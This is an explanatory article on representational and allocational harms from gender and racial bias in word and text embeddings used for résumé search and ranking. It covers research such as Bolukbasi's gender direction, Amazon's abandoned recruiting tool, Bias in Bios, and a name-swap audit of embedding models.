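# Representational and allocational harms from biased language representations in hiring and ranking systems

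## The two kinds of harm and where the distinction came from

Representational harm and allocational harm are two ways a biased computer system can wrong a social group. Suppose a recruiter searches a résumé database for "software engineer", and the search tool sorts the results by relevance but ranks well-qualified women so low that the first page shows almost only men. The women further down lose interviews they had a fair claim to. This is an allocational harm (also called "allocative"), in which a system unfairly withholds resources or opportunities from members of a group. The page also causes a representational harm by portraying engineers as men. Representational harms occur when a system stereotypes, demeans, misdescribes or leaves out a social group.

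The list causes both kinds of harm here, but not to the same people. The lost interviews affect particular women whose résumés were in the database, while the picture of engineers as men affects women generally, including those who will never apply for an engineering job. Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, define a representational harm as one that concerns the standing of a whole group and so affects every member.

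Representational harm can also occur without allocational harm. *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms* (Chien and Danks, 2024) describes a loan applicant whom an algorithm labels a credit risk but still approves. The applicant gets the money, but if the label is wrong, it may leave them with a worse opinion of themselves.

### The 2017 paper and the keynote

Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach drew the distinction in a 2017 conference paper, "The Problem With Bias: Allocative Versus Representational Harms in Machine Learning". They wrote it for the yearly meeting of SIGCIS, a scholarly group on computing, information and society, which was scheduled for 29 October at a hotel in Philadelphia (Nooney, 2017, *Announcing SIGCIS 2017 Conference Schedule*). No full version of the paper seems to be in circulation. Crawford's list of publications links the title to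 the conference programme rather than to a text, and the call for papers asked for an abstract of only 350 to 400 words.

Later authors still cite the paper regularly, so its definitions mostly reach readers through restatements. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 146 papers on bias in language technology, gives the clearest one. Barocas and Wallach, two of the four people who wrote the original paper, also co-wrote the survey. It defines allocational harms as those that arise when an automated system allocates resources such as credit, or opportunities such as jobs, unfairly to different social groups. Representational harms arise when a system portrays some groups less favourably than others, demeans them, or fails to recognise that they exist.

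Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft and a co-founder of the research institute AI Now, took the idea to a much larger audience that December. She gave a keynote, "The Trouble with Bias", at the machine-learning conference NIPS (now NeurIPS) in Long Beach, California. Wired's *Artificial Intelligence Seeks an Ethical Conscience* reported that nearly 8,000 researchers attended the conference and that the talk contained no equations.

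The keynote survives as a video recording, and the AI Now Institute directs readers to it. The official abstract, NeurIPS's *The Trouble with Bias*, mentions neither kind of harm. The argument is available in writing only through other people's accounts, chiefly Gizmodo's news report *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias* and notes on the talk and its slides from the publisher Packt Hub. The notes are useful but careless in places. For example, one heading mislabels the kinds of representational harm as "allocative".

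Crawford set the two harms side by side in a small table, which *Bias I* (2026), a personal guide to the subject, reproduces.

| Allocational harm | Representational harm |
|---|---|
| Immediate | Long-term |
| Easily quantifiable | Difficult to formalize |
| Discrete | Diffuse |
| Transactional | Cultural |

In the résumé search, the allocation happens at one moment, when the recruiter stops reading and picks whom to call. An auditor can take the list of people called, count the women and compare. Chien and Danks likewise say that allocational harms have received attention because lost jobs, lost wages and refused loans are all observable. The page of men adds only a little to what the recruiter already believes about engineers from years of other pages and other offices, so an auditor can't find its effect in any single transaction.

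The table describes tendencies and is a poor test. Being refused a job can lower someone's earnings for years, and a slur in a search box hurts immediately. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) places part of the representational harm at the moment a system produces its output, because the output itself reproduces a harmful social ranking. Changes in people's beliefs can come then or later.

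### Kinds of representational harm

Packt Hub's notes on the keynote list five kinds of representational harm. *The Ethics of AI in Education* (2024) attributes the same five to the four-author paper. Many of Crawford's examples were pictures, but each kind of harm has a counterpart in language technology.

- **Stereotyping** attaches a trait to a whole group. Crawford pointed to research on the distances between gendered pronouns and the names of occupations in word embeddings, which the next part explains. Another example was Google Translate, which swapped the genders of pronouns when it handled Turkish, a language whose pronouns carry none.
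- **Under-representation** shows too few members of a group. Crawford's case was an image search for "CEO" with a single woman at the very bottom of the page. For text, Stańczak and Augenstein (2021), in *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, observe that available writing mainly discusses and quotes men, and researchers train their models on that writing.
- **Denigration** uses offensive or culturally inappropriate labels. The keynote's example was the list of endings that a search box offered to people who had typed "jews should".
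- **Failure of recognition** makes a group invisible to a system. Crawford spoke of camera software that took Asian faces to be blinking. In language, Blodgett and colleagues cite work by the linguist Emily Bender on people whom search engines miss because of the way they use language. A résumé that describes ordinary engineering work in unfamiliar terms could meet the same fate.
- **Ex-nomination** treats one group as the norm by leaving it unnamed. Stańczak and Augenstein illustrate it with "politician" beside "female politician".

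Others have revised this list. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) adds alienating social groups, denying people the chance to identify themselves, and treating social categories as fixed and natural. Corvi and colleagues use only stereotyping, demeaning and erasure, but define each more tightly. By their definition, a statement stereotypes a group when it presents the members as alike and different from outsiders, and also treats the trait in question as a mark of real membership. Even a flattering generalisation can therefore be a stereotype. Demeaning speech sets a group apart to its disadvantage without treating a trait as a mark of real membership. Erasure disregards real differences, as when someone denies that bisexuality exists.

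They want the extra precision because, they say, researchers use "harm" sometimes for what a system does and sometimes for what follows from it. They reserve the word for the consequence, the entrenchment of a social hierarchy, and treat stereotyping as the behaviour that brings it about. Chien and Danks locate the harm in people's changed beliefs, attention and feelings, and regard visible behaviour as only a symptom. *Fairness in representation* (2019) places it earlier, in how a system's data describe people before anyone has trained a model on them. These differences matter for hiring because a researcher who measures the vectors inside a résumé search tool and another who interviews the recruiters may both report a "representational harm" when they have measured different things.

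Some authors add another category to the original two. *Addressing Bias in LLMs* (2025), a study of AI-based recruitment, lists quality-of-service harm, which occurs when a system works less well for some groups than for others. It classifies the bias it studies as allocational, since the people affected lose access to a job. That seems right for hiring generally, because when software processes one group's résumés poorly, that group usually gets fewer interviews.

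### How software compares a résumé with a job

A word embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, called a vector. Software learns these numbers from large bodies of text, based on which words appear near each other, so words with similar uses end up with similar vectors. The Gradient's *What does it really mean for an algorithm to be biased?* gives the example of "doctor". If most doctors in the text are men, the word appears near male names more often, and its vector moves closer to theirs. The same article reports a 2017 study in *Science* by Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, who found that male names and pronouns were closer to words about careers, and female ones were closer to words about home and family.

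Such vectors are a fair record of how people have written English, but a poor tool for judging a person. The Gradient describes a hypothetical, carelessly designed résumé screener that estimates how "professional" a candidate is by measuring how close the résumé's words are to career words. This screener could give a woman a lower score because of her first name.

A text embedding model represents a whole document, such as a résumé or job advertisement, as a single vector, just as a word embedding represents a word. Two documents about similar work should get vectors that point in similar directions, even if they share few exact words. This appeals to recruiters because their older keyword searches for "developer" would miss a résumé that used "programmer" instead.

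Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way. For vectors *a* and *b*, multiply the matching numbers, add up the products, and divide by the two lengths:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The result runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. Real vectors hold hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the job advertisement is (3, 4) and one résumé is (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. A second résumé at (5, 0) scores 15/25, or 0.6. A third at (8, 6) also scores 0.96, because it points in the same direction as the first résumé and length doesn't affect the score. A search tool can rank résumés by these scores as a measure of relevance, so a stereotype in the vectors could affect the ranking.

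A chat model is a large language model that answers in text. An employer gives it the job description and the résumé and asks for a verdict. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of chat models as résumé screeners, asked for verdicts in two forms, a score from 0 to 100 and a yes-or-no decision on whether to shortlist the candidate. The audit keeps the 2017 distinction. It tests for allocational harm by checking whether adding a name to a résumé changes the candidate's chance of being shortlisted, and it covers representational harm in a separate experiment.

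Using language systems to allocate opportunities is fairly new. As recently as 2023, Katzman and colleagues wrote that these systems do not typically do so and are therefore less prone to allocational harm. That no longer holds in hiring. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes language models inside decision systems as a source of unequal access to jobs, housing and credit.

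### Where résumé screening sits

Employers first find candidates by advertising a post or by searching a database, as the recruiter did above. They then use the résumés to decide whom to interview, and make an offer after the interviews. Similar ranking software can serve both the search and the screening. An applicant who hears nothing at least knows that there was a job, while someone ranked 300th in a database search probably never learns that the search took place.

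Screening matters so much because later stages can't correct its mistakes. An interviewer can revise an unfair impression of a candidate they meet, but they never meet the people the software removed. Screening also turns small differences into large ones. If a recruiter has 500 résumés and time for 20, a candidate who drops from 20th place to 21st loses the interview, while one who drops from 300th to 400th loses nothing. Researchers call this top-*k* selection, in which only the *k* highest-ranked candidates (here 20) go forward. A ranking can therefore treat women worse on average without changing who gets an interview, or treat them nearly equally and still exclude several from the top 20.

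### Does one harm cause the other?

Crawford separated the two harms and, according to Packt Hub, also placed representational harm at the root of all allocational harm. Gizmodo reported that she illustrated this with a 2013 study by Latanya Sweeney, who found that searches for names common among Black Americans brought up advertisements for criminal background checks. An employer who looks up an applicant and sees such an advertisement may turn the applicant down. Crawford added that the association with crime is wrong even when nobody is hiring, a position researchers still debate.

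Papers that repeat the claim that representational harms cause allocational ones tend to soften it. *The Ethics of AI in Education* says representational harms are "often" at the root of allocational ones, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* attributes allocational disparities "in part" to representational biases in the training data. The softer versions are easier to defend because allocational harms can have other causes. In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) imagine a developer who trains a model on human ratings of past job candidates and finds that it rarely predicts that women are suitable. Adding more women to the data does not help, because the problem is in the raters' judgements. Women would lose jobs in this case even if the system's word vectors contained no stereotypes.

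A defender of the strong claim could answer that the raters learned their prejudice from a culture full of stereotypes. That may be true, but then almost nothing could count against the claim, and it doesn't help identify what to fix in the software. Evidence can settle the narrower question of whether stereotypes stored in word vectors, text vectors or chat models change which candidates an employer selects.

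For a long time, researchers mostly assumed that representational harms lead to allocational ones. Blodgett and colleagues found that 16% of the 146 papers they surveyed named an immediate representational harm alongside a more distant allocational one. When the immediate harm was stereotyping, the distant one was usually a hypothetical effect on résumé filtering. Thirty of the papers gave allocational harm as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. A proper test of the assumption has to measure both the stereotype and the selections in the same system, then check whether changing the stereotype changes who is selected.

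## How a stereotype in text vectors changes a candidate's rank

Writers mention men more often with some jobs and women more often with others, and word vectors reflect this difference. A candidate loses an interview because of the resulting stereotype only if it changes the résumés' similarity scores enough to move the candidate from above the recruiter's cut-off to below it. The stereotype can stop having an effect at any step in this process, for instance because the system never reads the candidate's name.

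Bias can also enter a ranking through a company's own records, when the company trains software to find people like those it chose before. Amazon's abandoned résumé tool is the best-known example.

### Uneven text and the vectors it produces

In *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019) counted the pronouns in the One Billion Word Benchmark, the text used to train an early language model, ELMo. They also counted how often those pronouns appeared with occupations stereotyped as male or female. The last column below shows one of their figures divided by the other.

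| | Male pronouns | Female pronouns | Male per female |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole collection | 5,300,000 | 1,600,000 | 3.3 |
| With stereotypically male occupations | 170,000 | 33,000 | 5.2 |
| With stereotypically female occupations | 81,000 | 36,000 | 2.3 |

Male pronouns outnumber female ones in every row, even the one for jobs such as nursing. The stereotype shows up only when the rows are compared with the overall male-to-female ratio of 3.3. Stereotypically male occupations are well above that ratio, and stereotypically female ones are below it. Methods for learning word vectors make roughly this kind of comparison, because they weigh how often two words appear together against how common each word is.

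Software that only counted neighbouring words could get a stereotype backwards. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) point out in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* that "male nurse" is several times more common in text than "female nurse", since writers tend to leave out what readers will assume. In the vectors they studied, "nurse" is still closer to "female" than to "male", because it shares many of its contexts with words about women.

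Rekabsaz and West (2018), in *Measuring Societal Biases in Text Corpora via First-Order Co-occurrence*, argue that relying on shared contexts brings unrelated concepts into the measurement of bias. They estimated direct co-occurrence instead, and their figures matched the gender make-up of US occupations more closely. Direct co-occurrence may be the better way to study a body of text, but a résumé search tool compares the vectors themselves, so any unrelated associations in them affect the ranking too.

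Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, compared the gender lean of occupation words in vectors trained on Google News with women's share of each occupation in 2015. Women's share accounted for 46% of the variation in gender lean. For a set of occupations that crowd workers had rated for gender stereotypes, the ratings accounted for 66% of the variation and women's share for 41%. When Garg and colleagues put both into one regression, only the ratings had a significant association with gender lean.

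The vectors therefore match people's beliefs about jobs more closely than they match who does those jobs, so an employer would have trouble defending a gendered ranking as a neutral reflection of the workforce.

### The gender direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to measure the gender lean of any word in the Google News vectors, which hold 300 numbers each. Subtracting the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" gives a vector that points from the male word towards the female one. One pair of words is unreliable because words have other uses ("man the station"), so they took ten pairs, including woman–man, mother–father and Mary–John. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, to the ten differences. A single direction, the gender direction *g*, accounted for most of the variation.

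A word's cosine with the gender direction shows whether the word leans female or male, and how strongly. The researchers used the simpler she–he difference to list the most extreme occupations. Those at the female end were homemaker, nurse, receptionist, librarian, socialite and hairdresser, and those at the male end were maestro, skipper, protégé, philosopher, captain and architect.

These positions agreed moderately with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation was (a rank correlation of 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed much better, at 0.81, with positions in a second set of vectors trained on web pages with a different method, so the lean is evidently not specific to Google News.

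The paper also gives a formula for the average lean over a set *N* of words that ought to be neutral:

DirectBias = (1/|*N*|) × Σ |cos(*w*, *g*)|^*c*

The exponent *c* sets how strict the measure is. With *c* = 1, each word counts in proportion to its lean. The average for 327 occupations is then 0.08, which is small on a scale where 1 means a word lies entirely along the gender direction. With *c* = 0, any lean counts in full. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest this stricter setting for uses such as choosing between applicants, where even a slight gender preference would be unacceptable.

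Later work has questioned whether one direction is enough to capture gender. Zhao and colleagues found two in ELMo, which gives a word a different vector in each sentence. One seemed to reflect the gender of the person in the sentence, and the other the gender stereotype of the occupation. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) cites a 2020 argument that gender information is spread over hundreds of directions. If so, a word can score zero on the gender direction without being neutral. Cosine similarity uses every number in a vector, so gender information that this score misses can still move a résumé up or down the ranking.

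### The search over 127 pages

To show how the vectors could affect people, Bolukbasi and colleagues described a web search for a computer science PhD student at Carnegie Mellon University ("cmu computer science phd student"). The university's directory had 127 pages that differed only in the students' names. Word vectors can improve such a search because they connect "graduate research assistant" with "phd student". But the paper says they also place computer science terms closer to male names than to female ones. If two pages differed only in the names John and Mary, a search engine using the vectors would rank John's higher.

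The paper presents this search as hypothetical and gives no scores or rankings for the 127 pages. *Quantifying and Reducing Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2016), a workshop paper by the same researchers, has a version closer to hiring, in which someone searches LinkedIn pages for a summer intern. It also states that the researchers did not know whether any mainstream search engine used word embeddings.

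The evidence for the link between names and computer science is weak too. The paper supports it with an analogy from the vectors, "John is to computer programmer as Mary is to homemaker". Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, found that the usual software for such analogies cannot answer with a word already in the question. When they removed this restriction, the answer to "man is to computer programmer as woman is to…" changed from "homemaker" to "computer programmer".

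Nissim and colleagues accept that word embeddings contain human biases and object only to this way of showing them. A more direct check would compare the cosine between "John" and "computer programmer" with the cosine between "Mary" and "computer programmer".

Bolukbasi and colleagues have better evidence that first names carry gender stereotypes. They asked crowd workers for words that people associate with women or men, such as "sewing" and "football", then checked whether each word's vector was closer to the vector for "Mary" or "John". The closer name matched the expected gender for 87% of the words.

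The directory is also an extreme case, because when pages match in everything except the name, even the smallest preference decides the whole order. Real résumés differ in many ways, so a small preference can only reorder candidates whose scores are already close.

### John and Mary in two dimensions

Suppose each vector has only two numbers, one for programming and one for maleness, with negative maleness meaning a female lean. The job description is at (0.96, 0.28), so it is mostly about programming and leans slightly male. John and Mary have identical experience. Because of their names, John's résumé is at (1, 0.2) and Mary's at (1, −0.2). The job vector has length 1 and each résumé has length 1.02, so the cosines are:

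- **John:** (0.96 × 1 + 0.28 × 0.2) / 1.02 = 0.996
- **Mary:** (0.96 × 1 − 0.28 × 0.2) / 1.02 = 0.886

John ranks above Mary. A third résumé, at (0.8, 0.6), shows less programming experience and a stronger male lean, yet it scores 0.936 and also ranks above Mary's.

Now move the job description to (1, 0), so that it has no gender lean. Both candidates score 0.98, although their names still carry gender. If *m* is the job's maleness and the names sit at *n* and −*n*, the difference between the two scores is

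2*mn* / √(1 + *n*²)

This is zero if either *m* or *n* is zero, so a stereotype changes the order of two otherwise identical résumés only when both the name and the job text have gender associations. If the job text is associated with women, *m* is negative and Mary ranks higher, so the same vectors that lower women's rankings in engineering could lower men's in nursing.

This example overstates the effect, because the job's lean of 0.28 is far above the average of 0.08 that Bolukbasi and colleagues found for occupation words. With a lean of 0.08, the difference between John's and Mary's scores shrinks from 0.11 to about 0.03. Whether that matters depends on how close together the other candidates' scores are.

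Many languages mark gender in job titles. Spanish has "abogado" for a male lawyer and "abogada" for a female one. In *Measuring Gender Bias in Job Title Matching for Grammatical Gender Languages*, García-Sardiña, Fabregat and colleagues (2025) used each form to search the same list of job titles. With one model, the top 20 results for "abogada" included eight assistant, associate or intern posts, compared with two for "abogado". This pair differed more than any other Spanish pair they tested with that model.

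### How a current system builds its list

*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes a text embedding model combined with cosine similarity as the core of modern systems for matching candidates to jobs. Working systems add other steps around that core, and some of these weaken the path from a name to a rank. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Candidate—Job Matching*, document a system at the staffing company ManpowerGroup:

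1. A large language model rewrites the job description as a short English text with fixed fields, such as role, skills, expertise and education. It also extracts keywords in the original language.
2. The system converts each résumé into the same kind of text and stores it.
3. An embedding model turns each text into a vector of 768 numbers and scales it to length 1.
4. The system narrows the search to candidates who live within a set distance of the job.
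5. A database ranks them by combining their vector similarity with an ordinary keyword score.
6. Further filters remove candidates who are unavailable, lack a required certificate or are on the client's exclusion list.

The résumé fields do not include the candidate's name. If the rewriting works as intended, the embedding model never receives "John" or "Mary", and the example above fails at the second step.

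The keyword score also reduces the effect of any bias in the vectors. The database ignores the sizes of the two scores and adds 1/(60 + place) for the candidate's place in each list (60 is the usual constant). A candidate who comes tenth in both lists gets 1/70 + 1/70, or 0.0286. If a stereotype lowers her to thirtieth in the vector list, her total drops to 1/90 + 1/70, or 0.0254, about what she would get if she came nineteenth in both.

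Simpler systems embed the whole résumé, including the name. In current models, each word's vector depends on the words around it, so gender information can spread from the name to the rest of the text. ManpowerGroup's embedding model averages the vectors for all the pieces of a text, so a name can affect the result by more than the roughly four-hundredth it would contribute in a 400-word résumé if each word had a fixed vector.

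Zhao and colleagues showed that ELMo's vector for an occupation word contains information about the person's gender from the rest of the sentence. They gave a classifier only the occupation word's vector from sentences that revealed the person's gender, and it identified the gender correctly for 95% of the men and 81% of the women. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) reports that large language models identified people's occupations from short biographies less accurately when the first name did not fit the stereotype for the job.

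### What the cut-off does

Recruiters read only part of a sorted list. *Mira-Embeddings-V1* (Liang and Cao, 2026) describes a system from the recruiting company OpenJobs AI that takes about 200 candidates for each job and reorders them by cosine similarity, with a small correction. The system is meant to place qualified people among the profiles a recruiter can realistically read. The improved version placed 78% of the qualified candidates in the top 50, and the other 22% ranked lower.

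How much a difference in scores matters depends on how strict the cut-off is. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply. Both groups' scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread, and the men's average is a quarter of a standard deviation higher. With this modest difference, a randomly chosen man outscores a randomly chosen woman 57% of the time.

Two measures describe the result. The selection gap is the difference between men's and women's selection rates. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, so 1 means the rates are equal.

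| Candidates selected | Men | Women | Selection gap | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top half (500) | 275 (55%) | 225 (45%) | 10 points | 0.82 |
| Top tenth (100) | 61 (12.2%) | 39 (7.8%) | 4 points | 0.64 |
| Top hundredth (10) | 6.6 (1.3%) | 3.4 (0.7%) | 0.6 points | 0.51 |

The scores are the same in every row. When the recruiter takes half the applicants, women are selected at about four fifths of the men's rate. When the recruiter takes ten people, the women's rate is about half the men's. The difference between the two rates shrinks, however, because few people of either gender are selected. An auditor who reported only that difference might conclude that a stricter cut-off was fairer.

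The ratio falls because the relative gap in height between the two bell curves widens towards the top. At *x* standard deviations above the midpoint between the two averages, there are e^(0.25*x*) men for every woman. This gives 1 man per woman at the midpoint, 1.38 at the cut-off for the top tenth and 1.80 at the cut-off for the top hundredth.

Some employers may prefer to set a minimum score rather than a fixed number of places, but the effect can be unpredictable. Before ManpowerGroup trained its embedding model on recruitment data, 6% of candidates scored 60 or more out of 100. Afterwards 95% did, although an independent chat model rated the candidates only slightly more relevant than before. With the same difference of a quarter of a standard deviation between men and women, a minimum score of 60 would give an impact ratio of about 0.61 before the training and 0.97 after it. An employer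 could therefore change the ratio this much by updating its software, even if the stereotype stayed the same.

These calculations work the same way whether a stereotype or a real difference in experience causes the gap in scores. A low impact ratio shows that the groups fared unequally. Calling the result an allocational harm also requires evidence that the inequality was unfair, for example from changing only the names and running the ranking again.

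### Learning from past hiring decisions

The gender association discussed so far came from general text such as news articles. An employer can also train a ranking tool on its own recruitment records. The tool then learns which résumé features were associated with success in the past, and can also learn the company's old preferences.

Dastin's Reuters report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), revealed the best-known case, citing five people familiar with the project. From 2014, a team at Amazon built programs to rate job applicants from one to five stars. One source said the company wanted to put in 100 résumés, get back the best five and hire them, which is top-*k* selection with *k* = 5.

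The team built 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and trained each to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. These résumés had been submitted over ten years, mostly by men. By 2015 the company had realised that the system was not rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. The system marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and marked down graduates of two women's colleges.

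The models also gave little weight to skills that most applicants had, such as common programming languages. This was partly sensible, since a skill that everyone lists cannot distinguish candidates, but it left more of the decision to other features. The tool favoured verbs that appeared more often on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

Dastin does not report exactly what outcome the models learned to predict, and the explanation depends on that outcome. Suppose 900 men and 100 women had applied, 40 of the women's résumés contained the word "women's", and the company had hired 10% of the men and 5% of the women. About 2 of those 40 women would have been hired (5%), compared with 93 of the other 960 applicants (9.7%). A model that predicts hiring would learn to give lower scores to résumés containing the word, because the company had favoured men.

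If the company had hired 10% of both groups, the same model would not learn to penalise the word. A model that scores résumés by their similarity to those of past hires still might, because only 4 of the 100 people hired would have used it. The shortage of women among the applicants would then be enough to cause the penalty, even though the company treated applicants equally. Amazon's tool could have gone wrong in either way, or both.

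Amazon edited the programs to treat the known terms neutrally, but the sources said the models might still sort people in other discriminatory ways. The company disbanded the team by the start of 2017. Besides showing gender bias, the tool often recommended unqualified people, and its results seemed almost random.

The Amazon case is good evidence that a ranking tool can learn to penalise signs of being a woman, but poor evidence about how many women lost jobs. Dastin gives no selection rates, and accounts of how Amazon used the tool differ. The sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied only on them. Amazon said the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates", though it did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations.

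Past decisions can also shape vector systems. Yashwant and colleagues trained their embedding model on pairs of jobs and résumés in which the candidate had progressed or been hired. For each job, training moves the successful candidate's résumé closer to the job's vector and pushes the other résumés in the same batch away. The researchers acknowledge that these records also reflect factors unrelated to a candidate's fit, including clients' preferences. If a client had tended to turn down women, women's résumés would appear in fewer of the successful pairs, and the model could learn to place résumés like theirs further from that client's jobs.

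### Proxies: when the name is absent

A proxy is a feature that indicates group membership without stating it. The women's colleges in the Amazon case are an obvious example. "Executed" is subtler, because many women also use the word and its presence on a résumé doesn't identify the writer's gender. It only has to be more common among men for a model to count it in their favour.

Proxies also exist in vectors that no one has trained on hiring records. Bolukbasi and colleagues noticed that "receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", although none of the three words refers to a gender. They called this indirect bias, and devised a measure of how much of the similarity between two words *w* and *v* comes from gender. With all vectors at length 1, the measure is

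β(*w*, *v*) = (*w* · *v* − *w*′ · *v*′) / (*w* · *v*)

where *w*′ and *v*′ are the same vectors after removing the part along the gender direction and scaling them back to length 1. Gender accounted for 67% of the similarity between "softball" and "receptionist", and 20% of that between "softball" and "bookkeeper". For "softball" and "pitcher" the figure was about zero, as it should be for two words that belong to the same sport.

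A résumé that mentions a softball team could therefore move slightly closer to a receptionist's job and further from jobs that lean male. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the employer deletes both names, but hobbies and word choice still put John's résumé at (1, 0.1) and Mary's at (1, −0.1). Their scores for the original job are then 0.983 and 0.927. Deleting the names halves the difference, but John still ranks first.

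Current embedding models pick up such clues. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) tested nine of them and found that deleting explicit references to gender from biographies did not remove all the implicit ones. ManpowerGroup's fixed fields probably exclude some proxies along with the name, since a softball team has no obvious place among them. But there is a field for education, so the name of a women's college could remain.

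A system can't ignore every feature that differs between men and women, because many of them are also qualifications. Bolukbasi and colleagues note that "mathematician" and "geometry" both have vectors that lean male, but the words are also similar because their meanings are related. Likewise, a degree from a women's college and experience as captain of a women's chess club both reveal an applicant's gender, but they are also evidence of education and leadership.

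## What tests of résumé ranking by text vectors found

*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) was the first large attempt to link biased text vectors to lost opportunities. The researchers trained software to recognise people's occupations from online biographies and compared how often it succeeded for women and for men. They described their subject as the "potential allocation harms" of biased representations. One of them, Hanna Wallach, had co-written the 2017 paper on the two kinds of harm.

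In later tests, which are closer to hiring, researchers rank résumés against job descriptions, change a name or a grammatical ending, and see who drops off the shortlist. These changes often alter the shortlist, but a stereotype about the job is only one possible reason. A model may also respond to how rare a name is, or to almost any change in the text.

### Recognising a surgeon

De-Arteaga and colleagues searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that began with a name followed by "is a" and an occupation. They collected 397,340 English biographies in 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers, and inferred each person's gender from pronouns. They then removed each biography's opening sentence, which stated the occupation, and trained classifiers to predict it from the rest.

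The researchers turned the text into numbers in three ways: a record of which words appear (a "bag of words"), an average of the word embeddings, and a neural network that reads the embeddings in order. For each occupation, they calculated the true positive rate, which is the share of its members the classifier recognised correctly. The bag-of-words classifier recognised 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female surgeons.

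As with surgeons, the classifier tended to be worse at recognising women in occupations that had fewer of them, and the same was true of men in occupations such as nursing. The correlation between women's share of an occupation and the gender gap in true positive rates was between 0.82 and 0.86, depending on how the text was represented.

Such a gap makes an existing imbalance worse. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data, or 0.171 women for every man. Among the surgeons whom the classifier recognised, the ratio was

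0.171 × (0.545 / 0.71) = 0.131

so women's share fell to 11.6%. The same thing happens whenever the smaller group also has the lower true positive rate. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated repeated use, with the people recognised in one round forming the pool for the next, and the imbalance kept growing. If the surgeons' gap stayed constant, ten rounds would reduce women's share to about 1.2%. That is a warning rather than a forecast, since no profession recruits only people whom a classifier has already recognised.

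Female surgeons might also write different biographies from male surgeons, for example because they have different specialisms. To isolate the effect of gendered words, the researchers removed first names and swapped words such as "she" and "he". The predicted occupation changed for 5.5% of biographies with the word record, 4.6% with the neural network and 12.2% with the averaged word embeddings. Some errors followed status as well as gender. Of the male paralegals whom the word-record classifier recognised only after the swap, it had first labelled 7.1% as attorneys.

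The researchers also trained the classifiers on biographies with first names and 11 gendered words, including "he", "she" and "Mr", removed. Accuracy stayed about the same and the gaps shrank, but the gaps still correlated with women's share of each occupation, at 0.71 to 0.74. A separate classifier predicted gender correctly from these scrubbed biographies 65.5% to 68.2% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The words that best predicted gender included "women", "husband" and "mother".

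### Why classifying occupations is not hiring

De-Arteaga and colleagues studied an occupation classifier and say that they do not directly consider ranking. A classifier could in principle recognise every surgeon, whereas a shortlist has a fixed number of places, so one candidate's gain is another's loss. Mistaking a surgeon for a physician does not in itself cause a job loss, but a recruiter might use the classifier to find surgeons online and would then miss a larger share of the women than of the men. The classifier's results don't show how the women it did find would rank against the men.

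The classifiers were also trained on labelled examples in which about 85% of surgeons were men, so "he" helped them predict that someone was a surgeon. A general search tool's embedding model, if not trained on such labels, could still associate surgery with men, but its training would not reward using pronouns to separate surgeons from physicians in the same way.

### Ranking 554 résumés under different names

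*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested résumé ranking directly, using 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from public datasets. The documents covered nine occupations, including chief executive, engineer, accountant and secondary school teacher.

Each résumé had a name at the top. The last name was always Williams, which is about equally likely to belong to a Black or a White American. The first name came from one of four lists of 20 names, one each for Black women, Black men, White women and White men. A later check used another 40 White names, for a total of 120.

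Wilson and Caliskan used three text embedding models, E5-Mistral, GritLM and SFR-Embedding-Mistral, to turn résumés and job descriptions into vectors. They compared each résumé with the job descriptions in its own occupation, which made 39,814 pairs, or about 3.2 million when each résumé was tested under 80 different names. For each job description, they selected the 10% of résumés with the highest cosine similarity to it. Since every résumé appeared equally often under each group's names, the groups should have been selected about equally often if the model was unbiased.

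With three models and nine occupations, there were 27 tests for each comparison. A test favoured a group if the group's share of the selected résumés was significantly larger, meaning chance would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time.

| Comparison | Tests favouring the first group | Tests favouring the second group | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black names | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
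| Male and female names | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37% |
| White men and White women | 18.5% | 25.9% | 55.6% |
| White women and Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% | 26% |
| Black women and Black men | 66.7% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| White men and Black men | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Male names had an overall advantage, but the results differed greatly by race. White men had no general advantage over White women, while Black men did worse than Black women in most tests and worse than White men in all 27. Auditors who looked only at gender would have concluded that the models favoured men and missed that Black men fared worst.

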